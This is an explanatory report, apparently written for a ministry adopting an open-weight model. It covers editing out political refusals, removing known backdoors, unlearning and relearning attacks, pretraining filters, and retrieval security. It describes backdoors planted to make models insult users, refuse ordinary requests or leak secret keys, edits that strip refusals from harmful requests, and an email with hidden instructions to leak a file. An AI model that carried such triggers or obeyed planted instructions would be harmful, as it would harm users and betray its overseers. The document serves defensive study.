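Newer models may produce fewer refusals to work with. In Frank's tests in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 sensitive questions, while two Qwen3.5 models from 2026 refused none and scored the maximum for following the Chinese government's narrative. The scores came from an AI judge that reports political evasion more often than people do, so they are more reliable for ranking models than as exact measurements. Comparing refused with answered questions would still give an engineer nothing to subtract in such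 a model. The engineer would need to compare slanted answers with factual ones instead.

Removing refusals also leaves a model's opinions in place. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a version that volunteers had edited to stop it refusing. The original refused in 23 of 27 answers about the events of 1989, and the edited version in none. The edit also brought back some facts. The original was about equally likely to agree that the army had fired on civilians and that it had not, while the edited version clearly favoured the first statement, which is true.

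The edited model still gave the claim that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. In Simplified Chinese, it also gave a probability of 0.60 to the claim that the 1989 protests were a "counter-revolutionary riot". Ko then added four sentences of instructions describing Taiwan's status as its government sees it, and the model followed them almost completely in English and both forms of Chinese. The instructions contained the test's answers, so this result shows only that the model could follow instructions. For a ministry that wants its assistant to state the government's position, the instructions may still be more useful than the edit.

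Ko also compared the main file of weights with the original and found that 144 of its 1,223 blocks differed, all of them in the places the volunteers had declared. An adopter who downloads an edited model can make the same comparison to find any changes outside the declared blocks. The comparison wouldn't show that the declared blocks contain only the declared edit, because someone could have fine-tuned them too.

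### Cutting out a known backdoor

A backdoor can also correspond to a direction in a model's activations. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes NEEDLE, a method that estimates this direction by comparing the model's activations on the same kinds of prompt with and without the trigger. The defender needs the model's weights and must know the trigger and how it appears in a prompt. With that knowledge, the defender can produce the planted response at will, so NEEDLE doesn't require the poisoned training data or a clean copy of the model.

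Kim and colleagues found that backdoor directions overlapped with the directions for refusing harmful requests. In one test, simply projecting out the backdoor raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 14.01 percentage points. A careless repair can therefore make a model less safe, and testing the trigger would not reveal this.

The two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let the backdoor direction be b = (0.6, 0.8) and the refusal direction r = (1, 0), and start again from h = (2, 1). The plain projection gives (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor but also cuts the refusal part from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE changes h only along u, the part of b that is at right angles to r. Here u = (0, 0.8), and

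h′ = h − u(b·h) / ‖u‖² = (2, 1) − (0, 0.8) × 2 / 0.64 = (2, −1.5)

This point has nothing left along b, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and its refusal part is still 2. The actual method protects four refusal directions and writes the change into the weights one layer at a time. After each layer, it corrects for any disturbance to refusals from earlier edits. In the same test, the method reduced the rise in harmful answers to 5.83 points.

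Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. The triggers made the models insult the user, refuse an ordinary request or insert a secret key into code. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Treatment | Gemma (Google) | Qwen (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with the trigger and normal answers | 29.4% | 29.6% |
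| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The last two treatments both require knowing the trigger, so comparing them is fairest. NEEDLE lowered scores on general tests by less than 1% on average. Its effect on safety is less certain. The share of harmful requests answered rose by an average of 3.95 percentage points in the treated Gemma models and fell by 3.74 points in the Qwen models. The improvement in Qwen came from a single backdoor, whose removal cut harmful answers by 28.52 points. Across the other five, harmful answers rose by about one point on average.

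Backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests were the hardest to remove, with attacks still succeeding up to 15.5% of the time afterwards. This may be because such a backdoor lies almost entirely along the refusal directions. In that case, u in the formula is close to zero, and the backdoor can hardly be cancelled without also cancelling the model's normal refusals.

NEEDLE would be useful to the ministry if a researcher published the trigger for a backdoor in the model it runs, but not before.

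### Training the model again after an edit

The ministry will probably want to fine-tune its edited model on its own letters, perhaps every year. Glass and colleagues tested whether an edit persists after further fine-tuning. They made two separate edits in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, one to suppress refusals of harmful requests and one to shorten answers. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each edited model, using one of two set-ups.

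In the supervised set-up, the models learned from a general collection of questions and answers, in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. In the reinforcement learning set-up, the scoring model gave harmful answers low scores, so this training also favoured refusing, but much more weakly. The table shows refusal rates on 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
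|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Glass and colleagues calculated how much of each edit's effect remained:

share kept = (rate before edit − rate after training) / (rate before edit − rate after edit)

For Llama 3.2, supervised training undid 62% of the edit's effect, leaving (97 − 63) / (97 − 8) = 38%. Averaged over the five models, supervised training undid 69% of the effect and reinforcement learning undid 2%. The two set-ups used different data and settings, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally undoes less of an edit.

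The edit for shorter answers lasted better, probably because the training data contained little that opposed it. It cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7, and the average was 68.6 after supervised training and 59.4 after reinforcement learning. After supervised training, the three Llama models kept the whole effect, but Qwen lost most of it and SOLAR lost all of it.

The refusals returned even though further training restored very little of what the edit had removed. Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices wrote along d before the edit, after it and after the further training. Training restored 0.4% of the original strength on average, and less than 2% in every run. By a second measure, which compared whole matrices, training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit. Models that recovered more of the behaviour had not clearly recovered more of the direction.

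A model can regain a behaviour without regaining the direction because the edit blocks only one route. The edited model can still recognise a harmful request and produce the words of a refusal. Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) once carried the signal from recognition to refusal. Training could make earlier layers send that signal along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to d, and make later layers respond to it there. The model would refuse again while its activations along d stayed at zero. This is only an illustration, because Glass and colleagues did not trace the routes their models used. They expect that removing the original direction again would not stop the recovered refusals, but they did not test that either.

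The edit had therefore suppressed the refusals without removing the model's ability to refuse. Political refusals may return in the same way, though Glass and colleagues did not study them. Fine-tuning on the ministry's own letters could be enough to bring them back, because official correspondence is full of polite refusals to comment or to release a document. In these models, a tiny share of refusals in the training data restored most of the lost behaviour. LoRA might disturb an edit less than full fine-tuning, but nobody has shown this for these edits.

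Compression can weaken an edit too. In another edited model Ko examined, made by NVIDIA, storing the weights as 4-bit numbers undid about half of the intended removal in 28 of the 100 changed matrices.

The ministry therefore has to test the model again after every round of training or compression, with harmful requests as well as political questions, because checking that the edit is still in the file is not enough. It would do better to finish fine-tuning first, then calculate the direction on the finished model and edit that model. If it uses steering instead, it can recalculate the vector after each round of training, which Glass and colleagues recommend where the software allows it.

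## Can knowledge be deleted from a trained model?

A projection edit cancels a single direction in a model's activations, which can be enough to weaken a behaviour such as refusing. The memorised personal details on the ministry's list may be thousands of separate facts, which are unlikely to share a direction. For facts like these, engineers use unlearning, which means training the model to do worse on the unwanted material.

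### What scrubbing originally meant

Golatkar and colleagues, who gave scrubbing its strict definition, began with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its owner could delete the output for "9", and the network would then label every nine as some other digit. But its weights might still contain everything it had learned about nines, and someone with access to them might be able to extract it.

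Golatkar and colleagues' method estimates where training would have ended without the unwanted data. In its simplest form, the new weights are

S(w) = w − B⁻¹∇Lᵣ(w)

Here Lᵣ is the loss on the data to keep, ∇Lᵣ is its slope at the current weights, and B is its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. Suppose a model has one weight and two training examples, whose losses are (w − 2)² and (w − 6)². Training on both examples gives w = 4. To make the model forget the second example, the engineer uses only the loss on the first. Its slope at 4 is 2 × (4 − 2) = 4 and its curvature is 2, so the weight decreases by 4 / 2 = 2, from 4 to 2. Training on the first example alone would also have given w = 2.

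The answer is exact only because these losses are simple parabolas. Real networks have more complicated losses, so Golatkar and colleagues added noise to cover the remaining error. For a language model with 7 billion weights, B would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, or about 49 billion billion entries, so engineers can only approximate it. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports that early methods of this kind do not transfer directly to large language models.

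*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the main methods up to the middle of 2026 and found none that makes a language model equivalent to one retrained without the data. One reason is that the same weights serve many purposes, so a change that removes one fact disturbs others. Another is that methods for tracing a document's influence assume a nearly linear response to small changes, which large networks don't have. Even if a method met the standard, it would be hard to confirm, because that requires comparison with a retrained model, which is too expensive to make.

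### Training a model to forget

Most methods for language models have a more modest aim. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that behaves like one retrained without the material, whether or not the weights match.

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss on its examples, and gradient ascent raises it by moving each weight the opposite way:

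w ← w + η · ∂L/∂w

The trouble is that the loss has no upper limit. It is about 4.6 for a token with a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 for one with a probability of 0.0001. Training therefore keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text, and soon ruins its ordinary writing. A variant called gradient difference adds a penalty for losing everything else. The software minimises

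−L(forget) + α · L(retain)

where "forget" is the unwanted material, "retain" is a sample of text that the model should still handle well, and α sets the balance. Without the original training data, the ministry would have to use a substitute such as general web text. Any ability that the substitute doesn't exercise has no protection.

NPO (negative preference optimisation) borrows from preference training and treats the unwanted passage as a rejected answer. If p is the probability that the model now gives the passage and p₀ is the probability that the original gave it, the loss is

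−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p/p₀))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. In practice, this multiplies each gradient ascent step by 2σ(β · log(p/p₀)). With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the passage has become a hundred times less likely, so the model degrades more slowly.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues point out that the push never quite reaches zero. Their method sets a target level of uncertainty for each token and stops when the model reaches it. In a test on news articles, it stayed stable through four successive rounds of unlearning, while the strongest competing method collapsed. This would matter to an office that receives new deletion requests every month. But the scores were based on the models' outputs, so they don't show what was left in the weights.

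RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the model's internal activations. It minimises

‖h − c·u‖² on the forget texts + α · ‖h − h₀‖² on the retain texts

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same activation in the original model, u is a fixed random vector and c sets its size. When the unwanted subject comes up, the later layers receive something close to noise and the model answers badly. On other subjects, the activations stay near their original values. RMU changes only some of the weights, which limits the damage, but Fang and colleagues say that methods of this kind often remove too little.

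### The relearning test

A model that answers badly may have lost the facts or may only have stopped stating them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test to distinguish the two:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another. Divide them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Unlearn both sets.
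3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone.
4. Ask it about V.

Suppose the ministry's model has memorised the home addresses of 500 officials. The engineers use an unlearning method to try to remove all 500, retrain the model on 400 of the correct addresses, and then ask it for the other 100. Knowing where 400 people live doesn't reveal where the rest live. If the model gets the 100 right, those addresses must have been in its weights all along, and the unlearning only stopped the model from outputting them.

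Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with material such as the dates of twentieth-century events. T had 628 questions and V had 157. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. All the unlearning used plain text, while the retraining and the final questions were multiple-choice, because a model that has lost a fact should fail in any format. They measured

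recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining / accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was above 88% with all three methods. Even perfect removal would leave it above zero, since guessing among four answers scores 25%. Deeb and Roger had limited the unlearning so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on other material, but stronger unlearning worked little better. When they applied RMU hard enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining on T still brought back most of the supposedly forgotten dates.

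The results were different for facts added by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays for invented people and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. This casts some doubt on TOFU, a popular benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a model on biographies of 200 invented authors. TOFU makes it easy to retrain a model without some of the biographies and compare the unlearned model with it. But a method that does well on TOFU may still fail on knowledge from pretraining, which is what an adopter inherits.

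A high recovery rate shows that the facts were still in the model, but a low rate doesn't show that they were gone. If unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might not recover V. Deeb and Roger tried a case like this by training a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. The model answered 35% of the hidden ones correctly, and retraining quickly raised this to 83%. The retraining test also can't measure the loss of a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

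### Why the facts come back so quickly

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation and a remedy in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded a model's activations on the material to forget and found that a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along those directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along the many minor directions.

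A simplified mathematical model of training predicts this pattern. After t steps of relearning, the share of the change reversed along direction k is roughly

1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · t)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. If c·σₖ² is 0.5 for a dominant direction and 0.005 for a minor one, ten steps reverse 99% of the change along the dominant direction and 5% along the minor one. The dominant directions carry features that related texts share, so training on any of those texts restores them for all.

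The remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts mostly on the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers toward right angles to their original values, and CIR removes dominant directions from each weight update. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on four-choice questions about cyberattacks and on a general knowledge test.

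| Treatment | Cyberattack questions after unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

RMU removed 28.9 points, and relearning restored 25.9 of them. The best combination removed 31.7 points with almost no loss of general knowledge, and relearning restored only 5.7. On biology questions, the original model scored 64.0%, while the model treated with this combination scored 26.4% after relearning, barely better than guessing. This is a large advance on 2024. Most of the improvement seems to come from CIR, since MCU made little difference when added to RMU alone. MCU did help when added to CIR, and subtracting random directions instead of the dominant ones gave a worse result.

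Xiao and colleagues focused on relearning and left compression and most prompt-based attacks to later work. Their formula implies that changes along the minor directions also wear away with enough steps, although they argue separately that relearning would struggle to reconstruct them.

### Rephrased questions and programming skills

In November 2026, Proud and Fram, two researchers at the company Reflection, published *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a broader set of tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They looked for a method that would remove a chosen ability, withstand both later fine-tuning and edits that strip out refusals, and leave neighbouring skills intact. None of the methods they tried did all of this. They did not try Xiao and colleagues' combination, so the two results don't conflict.

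Facts that seemed to be deleted often reappeared when the question was asked in a different form. Two versions of Qwen3-8B, trained to hide geography, refused all 159 test questions, such as one asking for the capital of Canada. Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model suggest candidates, and asked the Qwen models whether each was the capital, yes or no. When the right answer was on the list, the models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the untouched model. An attacker would have gained little from this, because the small model's own most frequent answer was right about as often over the full set. Still, a refusal to name a city is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone. Models treated with RMU behaved similarly. With the deepest edits, they often failed to prefer the correct completion of a sentence, but still identified every true answer in yes-or-no form.

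Proud and Fram also tried to remove the ability to program in Perl while preserving Python and Bash. They tested the model by running the programs it wrote. When RMU changed all 36 layers, the model's success rate declined slowly for several hundred steps, then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six steps. Such a sudden fall makes it hard for an engineer to stop at the right moment, and Bash often suffered before Perl had declined enough. Changing a single layer worked more smoothly and kept damage within the limits in all five runs, but fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability in every run.

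An adopter can also undo unlearning by accident. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can reverse it. The ministry should therefore finish training on its own letters before applying any unlearning method, and it should leave projection edits until last for the same reason.

### When rounding restores a fact

Engineers usually train with 32-bit numbers and save the finished weights in a 16-bit format. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, the available values near 0.0123 are about 0.00006 apart. If unlearning moves a weight by 0.00001, rounding will restore the old value in the saved file. Rounding can erase any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. Gentle unlearning consists largely of such small changes, because the engineer is trying not to damage anything else.

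In two of Proud and Fram's runs, the Perl programs became less likely during training, but the drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies. The engineers would therefore have deployed a different model from the one they measured during training. Coarser rounding can have a larger effect, and Proud and Fram cite a 2025 paper by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues in which 4-bit compression restored unlearned information.

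Rounding can also erase the effects of relearning. In the gentlest attack on a model that had lost its ability in Perl, 82% of the recovered ability disappeared when the model was rounded to 16 bits. Rounding is not a defence, though, because an attacker can train with larger steps, and ability recovered that way survived rounding almost entirely.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A base developer, unlike an adopter, can avoid ever teaching the model the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A program searched the training documents for terms connected with biological threats. In the stricter version, it discarded every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining set. In another version, a classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents used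 in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models' other abilities did not measurably decline.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The models still did much worse than an unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining had failed at least ten times sooner. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid one of them, circuit breaking, which scrambles activations much as RMU does. The same Wikipedia training had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

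Further training uncovers facts that an unlearned model still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn them for the first time. That takes more text, but it is possible. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much, and their attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They think an attacker would find it harder to collect good material. The fairly harmless collection they used, including its accompanying questions, cost its makers more than $200,000.

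They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Filtering can't stop a model from using facts given in its input.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine as a harmless stand-in, removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They measured the effect by counting how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

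| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, DETER required more than 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is still tiny, perhaps the length of fifteen novels. The figure in *Deep Ignorance* was 300 million, but the two experiments had different endpoints, so the results don't conflict. A small model can probably learn the typical wording of medical papers long before it can answer specialist questions. DETER also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

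The ministry can't use either method, since both act during pretraining. The model it downloads has already learned the material, and the ministry has neither the data nor the budget to pretrain a new one. O'Brien and colleagues mention a partial alternative. Lee and colleagues (2025) trained new student models by distillation on filtered data, but those students had at most 500 million parameters, and a capable one would be expensive to train. In practice, an adopter that wants a filtered model has to choose one whose developer filtered the pretraining data. Several developers have said that they filter harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

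### Who should be kept from the knowledge?

Unlearning can keep a minister's address out of drafts for a clerk who isn't trying to extract it, if engineers test several kinds of request, including letters and yes-or-no questions. A filter on the model's answers would often be simpler, and it wouldn't damage the model's other abilities.

Keeping knowledge out of reach is much harder when someone holds the weights, because that person can remove the filter, rephrase questions without limit and use the relearning test as an attack. Shankar and colleagues argue that how thorough removal must be depends on this kind of access. They consider suppression sufficient against people who try to get a model to reproduce copyrighted text through ordinary prompts. For dangerous knowledge and backdoors, where an attacker may have the weights, they call for true forgetting, which none of the methods they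 reviewed provides. Deeb and Roger note that making information hard enough to reach may sometimes be sufficient for safety, but that researchers have often overestimated how hard it is to reach.

Unlearning in a public open-weight model does very little to keep knowledge from a determined outsider, who can download the original. The ministry could remove all knowledge of nerve agents from its own copy, and the unaltered model would still be on Hugging Face. Stronger unlearning matters more to a base developer that has not yet released its weights, or to an organisation with a legal duty to erase personal data from the copy it runs.

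The ministry's own letters are the exception, since no outsider can download those. If it has fine-tuned the model on them and later has to delete some, it can repeat the fine-tuning from the original weights without those letters, instead of using an unlearning method. The new model was never trained on the deleted letters, which is the standard that Golatkar and colleagues set, and retraining on a few thousand letters takes little computation. The ministry only has to keep the original download and a record of which letters it used, and destroy the old fine-tuned copies.

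## What does retrieval change, and what does it leave in place?

The ministry could avoid retraining after every deletion by never training the model on its letters. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the letters stay in a searchable store instead. The review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes RAG as the default for companies whose model has to answer questions about their own documents.

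### One question on a closed network

Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant how long an applicant has to appeal against a residence decision. The limit was 14 days when the base developer trained the model, but parliament has since extended it to 30.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the ministry's documents into passages, because a whole statute may not fit into the model's input and most of it would be irrelevant. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) used passages of 1,000 tokens that overlapped by 200. With those settings, a circular of 2,600 tokens becomes three passages, covering tokens 1 to 1,000, 801 to 1,800 and 1,601 to 2,600. Because of the overlap, a sentence cut off at the end of one passage will usually appear whole in the next.

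A second, smaller model, called an embedding model, then converts each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When the question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the search program measures how closely its vector q points in the same direction as each passage's vector p:

similarity = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

If we used three numbers instead of a thousand, the question might become (4, 3, 0). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). The passages in this invented example already have length 1.

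| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against residence decisions | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| Fees for residence permits | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Parking at the ministry | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

The search returns the passages with the highest scores. The score reflects a passage's subject, not whether it is still in force, so the repealed 14-day rule would score about as high as the new one. The ministry has to remove repealed texts from the store or date every passage so the search can filter by date. Many systems also combine vector search with keyword search, which is better at finding an exact case number.

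In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) added another step. After retrieving 20 passages, they had an additional model read each one together with the question, and kept the best four. All their components can run offline, whereas Spörer's embedding model is available only through OpenAI's servers. The ministry also inherits its embedding model from another developer, and a poor one could keep relevant documents from reaching the assistant.

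The software also limits the search to documents this caseworker may read. It then assembles a prompt containing the question, the passages with their titles and dates, and an instruction to answer only from those passages and name the source. The model answers that the applicant has 30 days and cites the relevant section of the act, which the caseworker can open and check.

None of this changes the weights. If w stands for the weights, the model calculates

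p(answer | question; w)

without retrieval, and

p(answer | instruction, passages, question; w)

with it. The old 14-day limit, the political refusals and any backdoor are still in w.

With retrieval, a model's answers depend heavily on the search. Spörer asked 20 models 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports. They answered 77.9% correctly when the retrieved passages contained enough information, and 12.0% when they didn't. Failed searches accounted for 48.9% of all errors, so a ministry unhappy with its assistant's answers should check the search before replacing the model.

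### Adding facts by training or by search

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) explains that facts stored in weights are expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. With retrieval, the ministry can replace one document when the appeal period changes, and the next answer can use the new text.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, after the models' training ended. Each question required combining several facts, and guessing would score 25%.

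| Model | Unchanged | Further pretraining on the articles | Retrieval | Fine-tuning on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Fine-tuning on questions and answers scored highest, but it had a large advantage. One AI model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same short passages, so many test questions probably closely resembled training questions. The fine-tuned models also only had to pick one of four options, which is easier than writing an answer. A ministry would need training questions that covered all its documents, and new ones after every amendment. If it trained the model on the documents alone, it could expect a gain closer to the four to seven points in the second column.

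*DKL* (2026), from IBM and the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, raises the same objection to fine-tuning on questions, but adds that retrieval fails when the search returns wrong or incomplete passages. It proposes training the base model on the documents, then merging the changed weights into the version that follows instructions. Nobody has to write questions for this method, but the ministry would still have to repeat the training when the law changed.

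Models can also fail to generalise from facts they learn by fine-tuning. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites research showing that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn that "B is A". A model trained on "The head of the appeals office is Maria Lind" might therefore fail to answer "What post does Maria Lind hold?" The same model could probably answer if the sentence were in its prompt, because models generalise much better from text in the prompt than from fine-tuning.

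More seriously, fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate about facts it already knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly in fine-tuning, and that their tendency to state falsehoods rises linearly with the number they learn.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced this on newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it had already learned and 8,000 new ones, then tested it on other facts it had learned beforehand. Accuracy on those other facts first reached 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new ones. When the training contained only facts the model had already learned, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts had caused the drop. LoRA did little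 to prevent it at any of the ranks they tried.

The damage seems to come from similarity between the new names and those the model already knows. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model that an invented city with a realistic name was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. A ministry's files are full of people and places with ordinary names, so they are the kind of material that causes this damage.

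This fault now has a partial remedy. Kaplan and colleagues kept a copy of the model from early in training and penalised the later model for drifting from the copy's output probabilities. The model learned the new facts almost as well, and accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that an earlier remedy, mixing old facts into the training data, helped only partly.

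For the ministry, this suggests using fine-tuning to teach the assistant what a good summary looks like and retrieval to supply the law. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) put more weight on fine-tuning and regard retrieval as a complement to it. They work for Microsoft, which sells a fine-tuning service, but they also explain why fine-tuning is awkward for confidential files.

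### Different files for different staff

A fine-tuned model may reveal anything it learned, verbatim or in paraphrase, to anyone who uses it. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose that only people authorized to read every document in the training set be allowed to use the model.

Suppose Anna may read files 1, 2 and 3, Ben may read files 1 and 2, and Carla may read files 2 and 3. Only Anna may use a model trained on all three files, and a model for all three people can be trained only on file 2. With thousands of files and hundreds of staff, the ministry would have to choose between a model that few people may use and one trained on few of the files. Microsoft's product searches for groups of people and documents that ease this trade-off.

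Retrieval avoids the problem by checking permissions for each question, but the timing of the check matters. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on defences for RAG, identifies searching everything and removing forbidden passages afterwards as the riskier design. In one test that the survey cites, this design exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Designs that enforced permissions inside the database, before it returned anything, had no such leaks in the tests.

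A fixed list of rules also did better than an AI filter that judged from a user's role what that person should see. The rules scored 0.93 to 0.94 on a combined measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, and the AI filter scored 0.89. But rules depend on correct labels, so if a clerk files a confidential report as public, the search will treat it as public.

Checking only the requester's permissions can be insufficient. Bhatt and colleagues describe an assistant that drafts an official's reply to an email. The official is allowed to read a confidential file but the recipient is not, and the incoming email could contain hidden instructions to include the file's contents in the draft. Bhatt and colleagues recommend retrieving only what every recipient is allowed to see.

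### Deleting a document

The ministry can remove a letter from a retrieval system by deleting the file and its passages from the store. The model was never trained on the letter, so its weights don't need to change. Deleting them is much closer to true removal than any unlearning method can get.

However, deleted data can remain here too. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) examined three implementations of a common type of vector index. The software typically marks a vector as deleted but leaves it on the disk, where someone with access to the raw files can recover it. The researchers identified the right person from the vectors of deleted face photographs 99% of the time.

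Recovering text seems to be harder. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, text recovered from deleted vectors scored 0.207, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The standard recovery tool scored only 0.009 on clinical notes, perhaps only because it couldn't handle medical language, so a better tool might recover more.

One remedy is to encrypt the vectors and throw away the key on deletion. When Chakraborttii and colleagues did this, it took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and reduced the recovery of personal data to zero in their tests. Rebuilding the index also works. The ministry then has to deal with backups and any saved answers that quote the letter, as it would for any other database. Germany's joint conference of data protection authorities, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025), has published legal and technical guidance for companies and public bodies that use RAG.

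### When the document contradicts the model

In the caseworker's question, the document gives 30 days, but the model learned 14. Earlier studies disagreed about which one models usually follow. Models ignored a contradicting document about 47% of the time in a 2021 study, but followed it about 96% of the time in a 2024 study.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap mainly to document quality. The older study swapped one name for another in an existing passage, which left clues that something was wrong, while the newer one used fluent passages written for the purpose. He then showed five models false one-sentence claims about facts such as who directed a film. DeepSeek V3 accepted them 94 to 97% of the time, and Llama 4 accepted 95% of those about obscure subjects and 72% of those about famous ones.

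Instructions made the largest difference. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the three closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google followed the document in 6 to 12% of cases, compared with 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek, the two open models. Someone deploying an open model can therefore get it to follow a document fairly easily, but may struggle to make it rely on its own knowledge when the document could be wrong.

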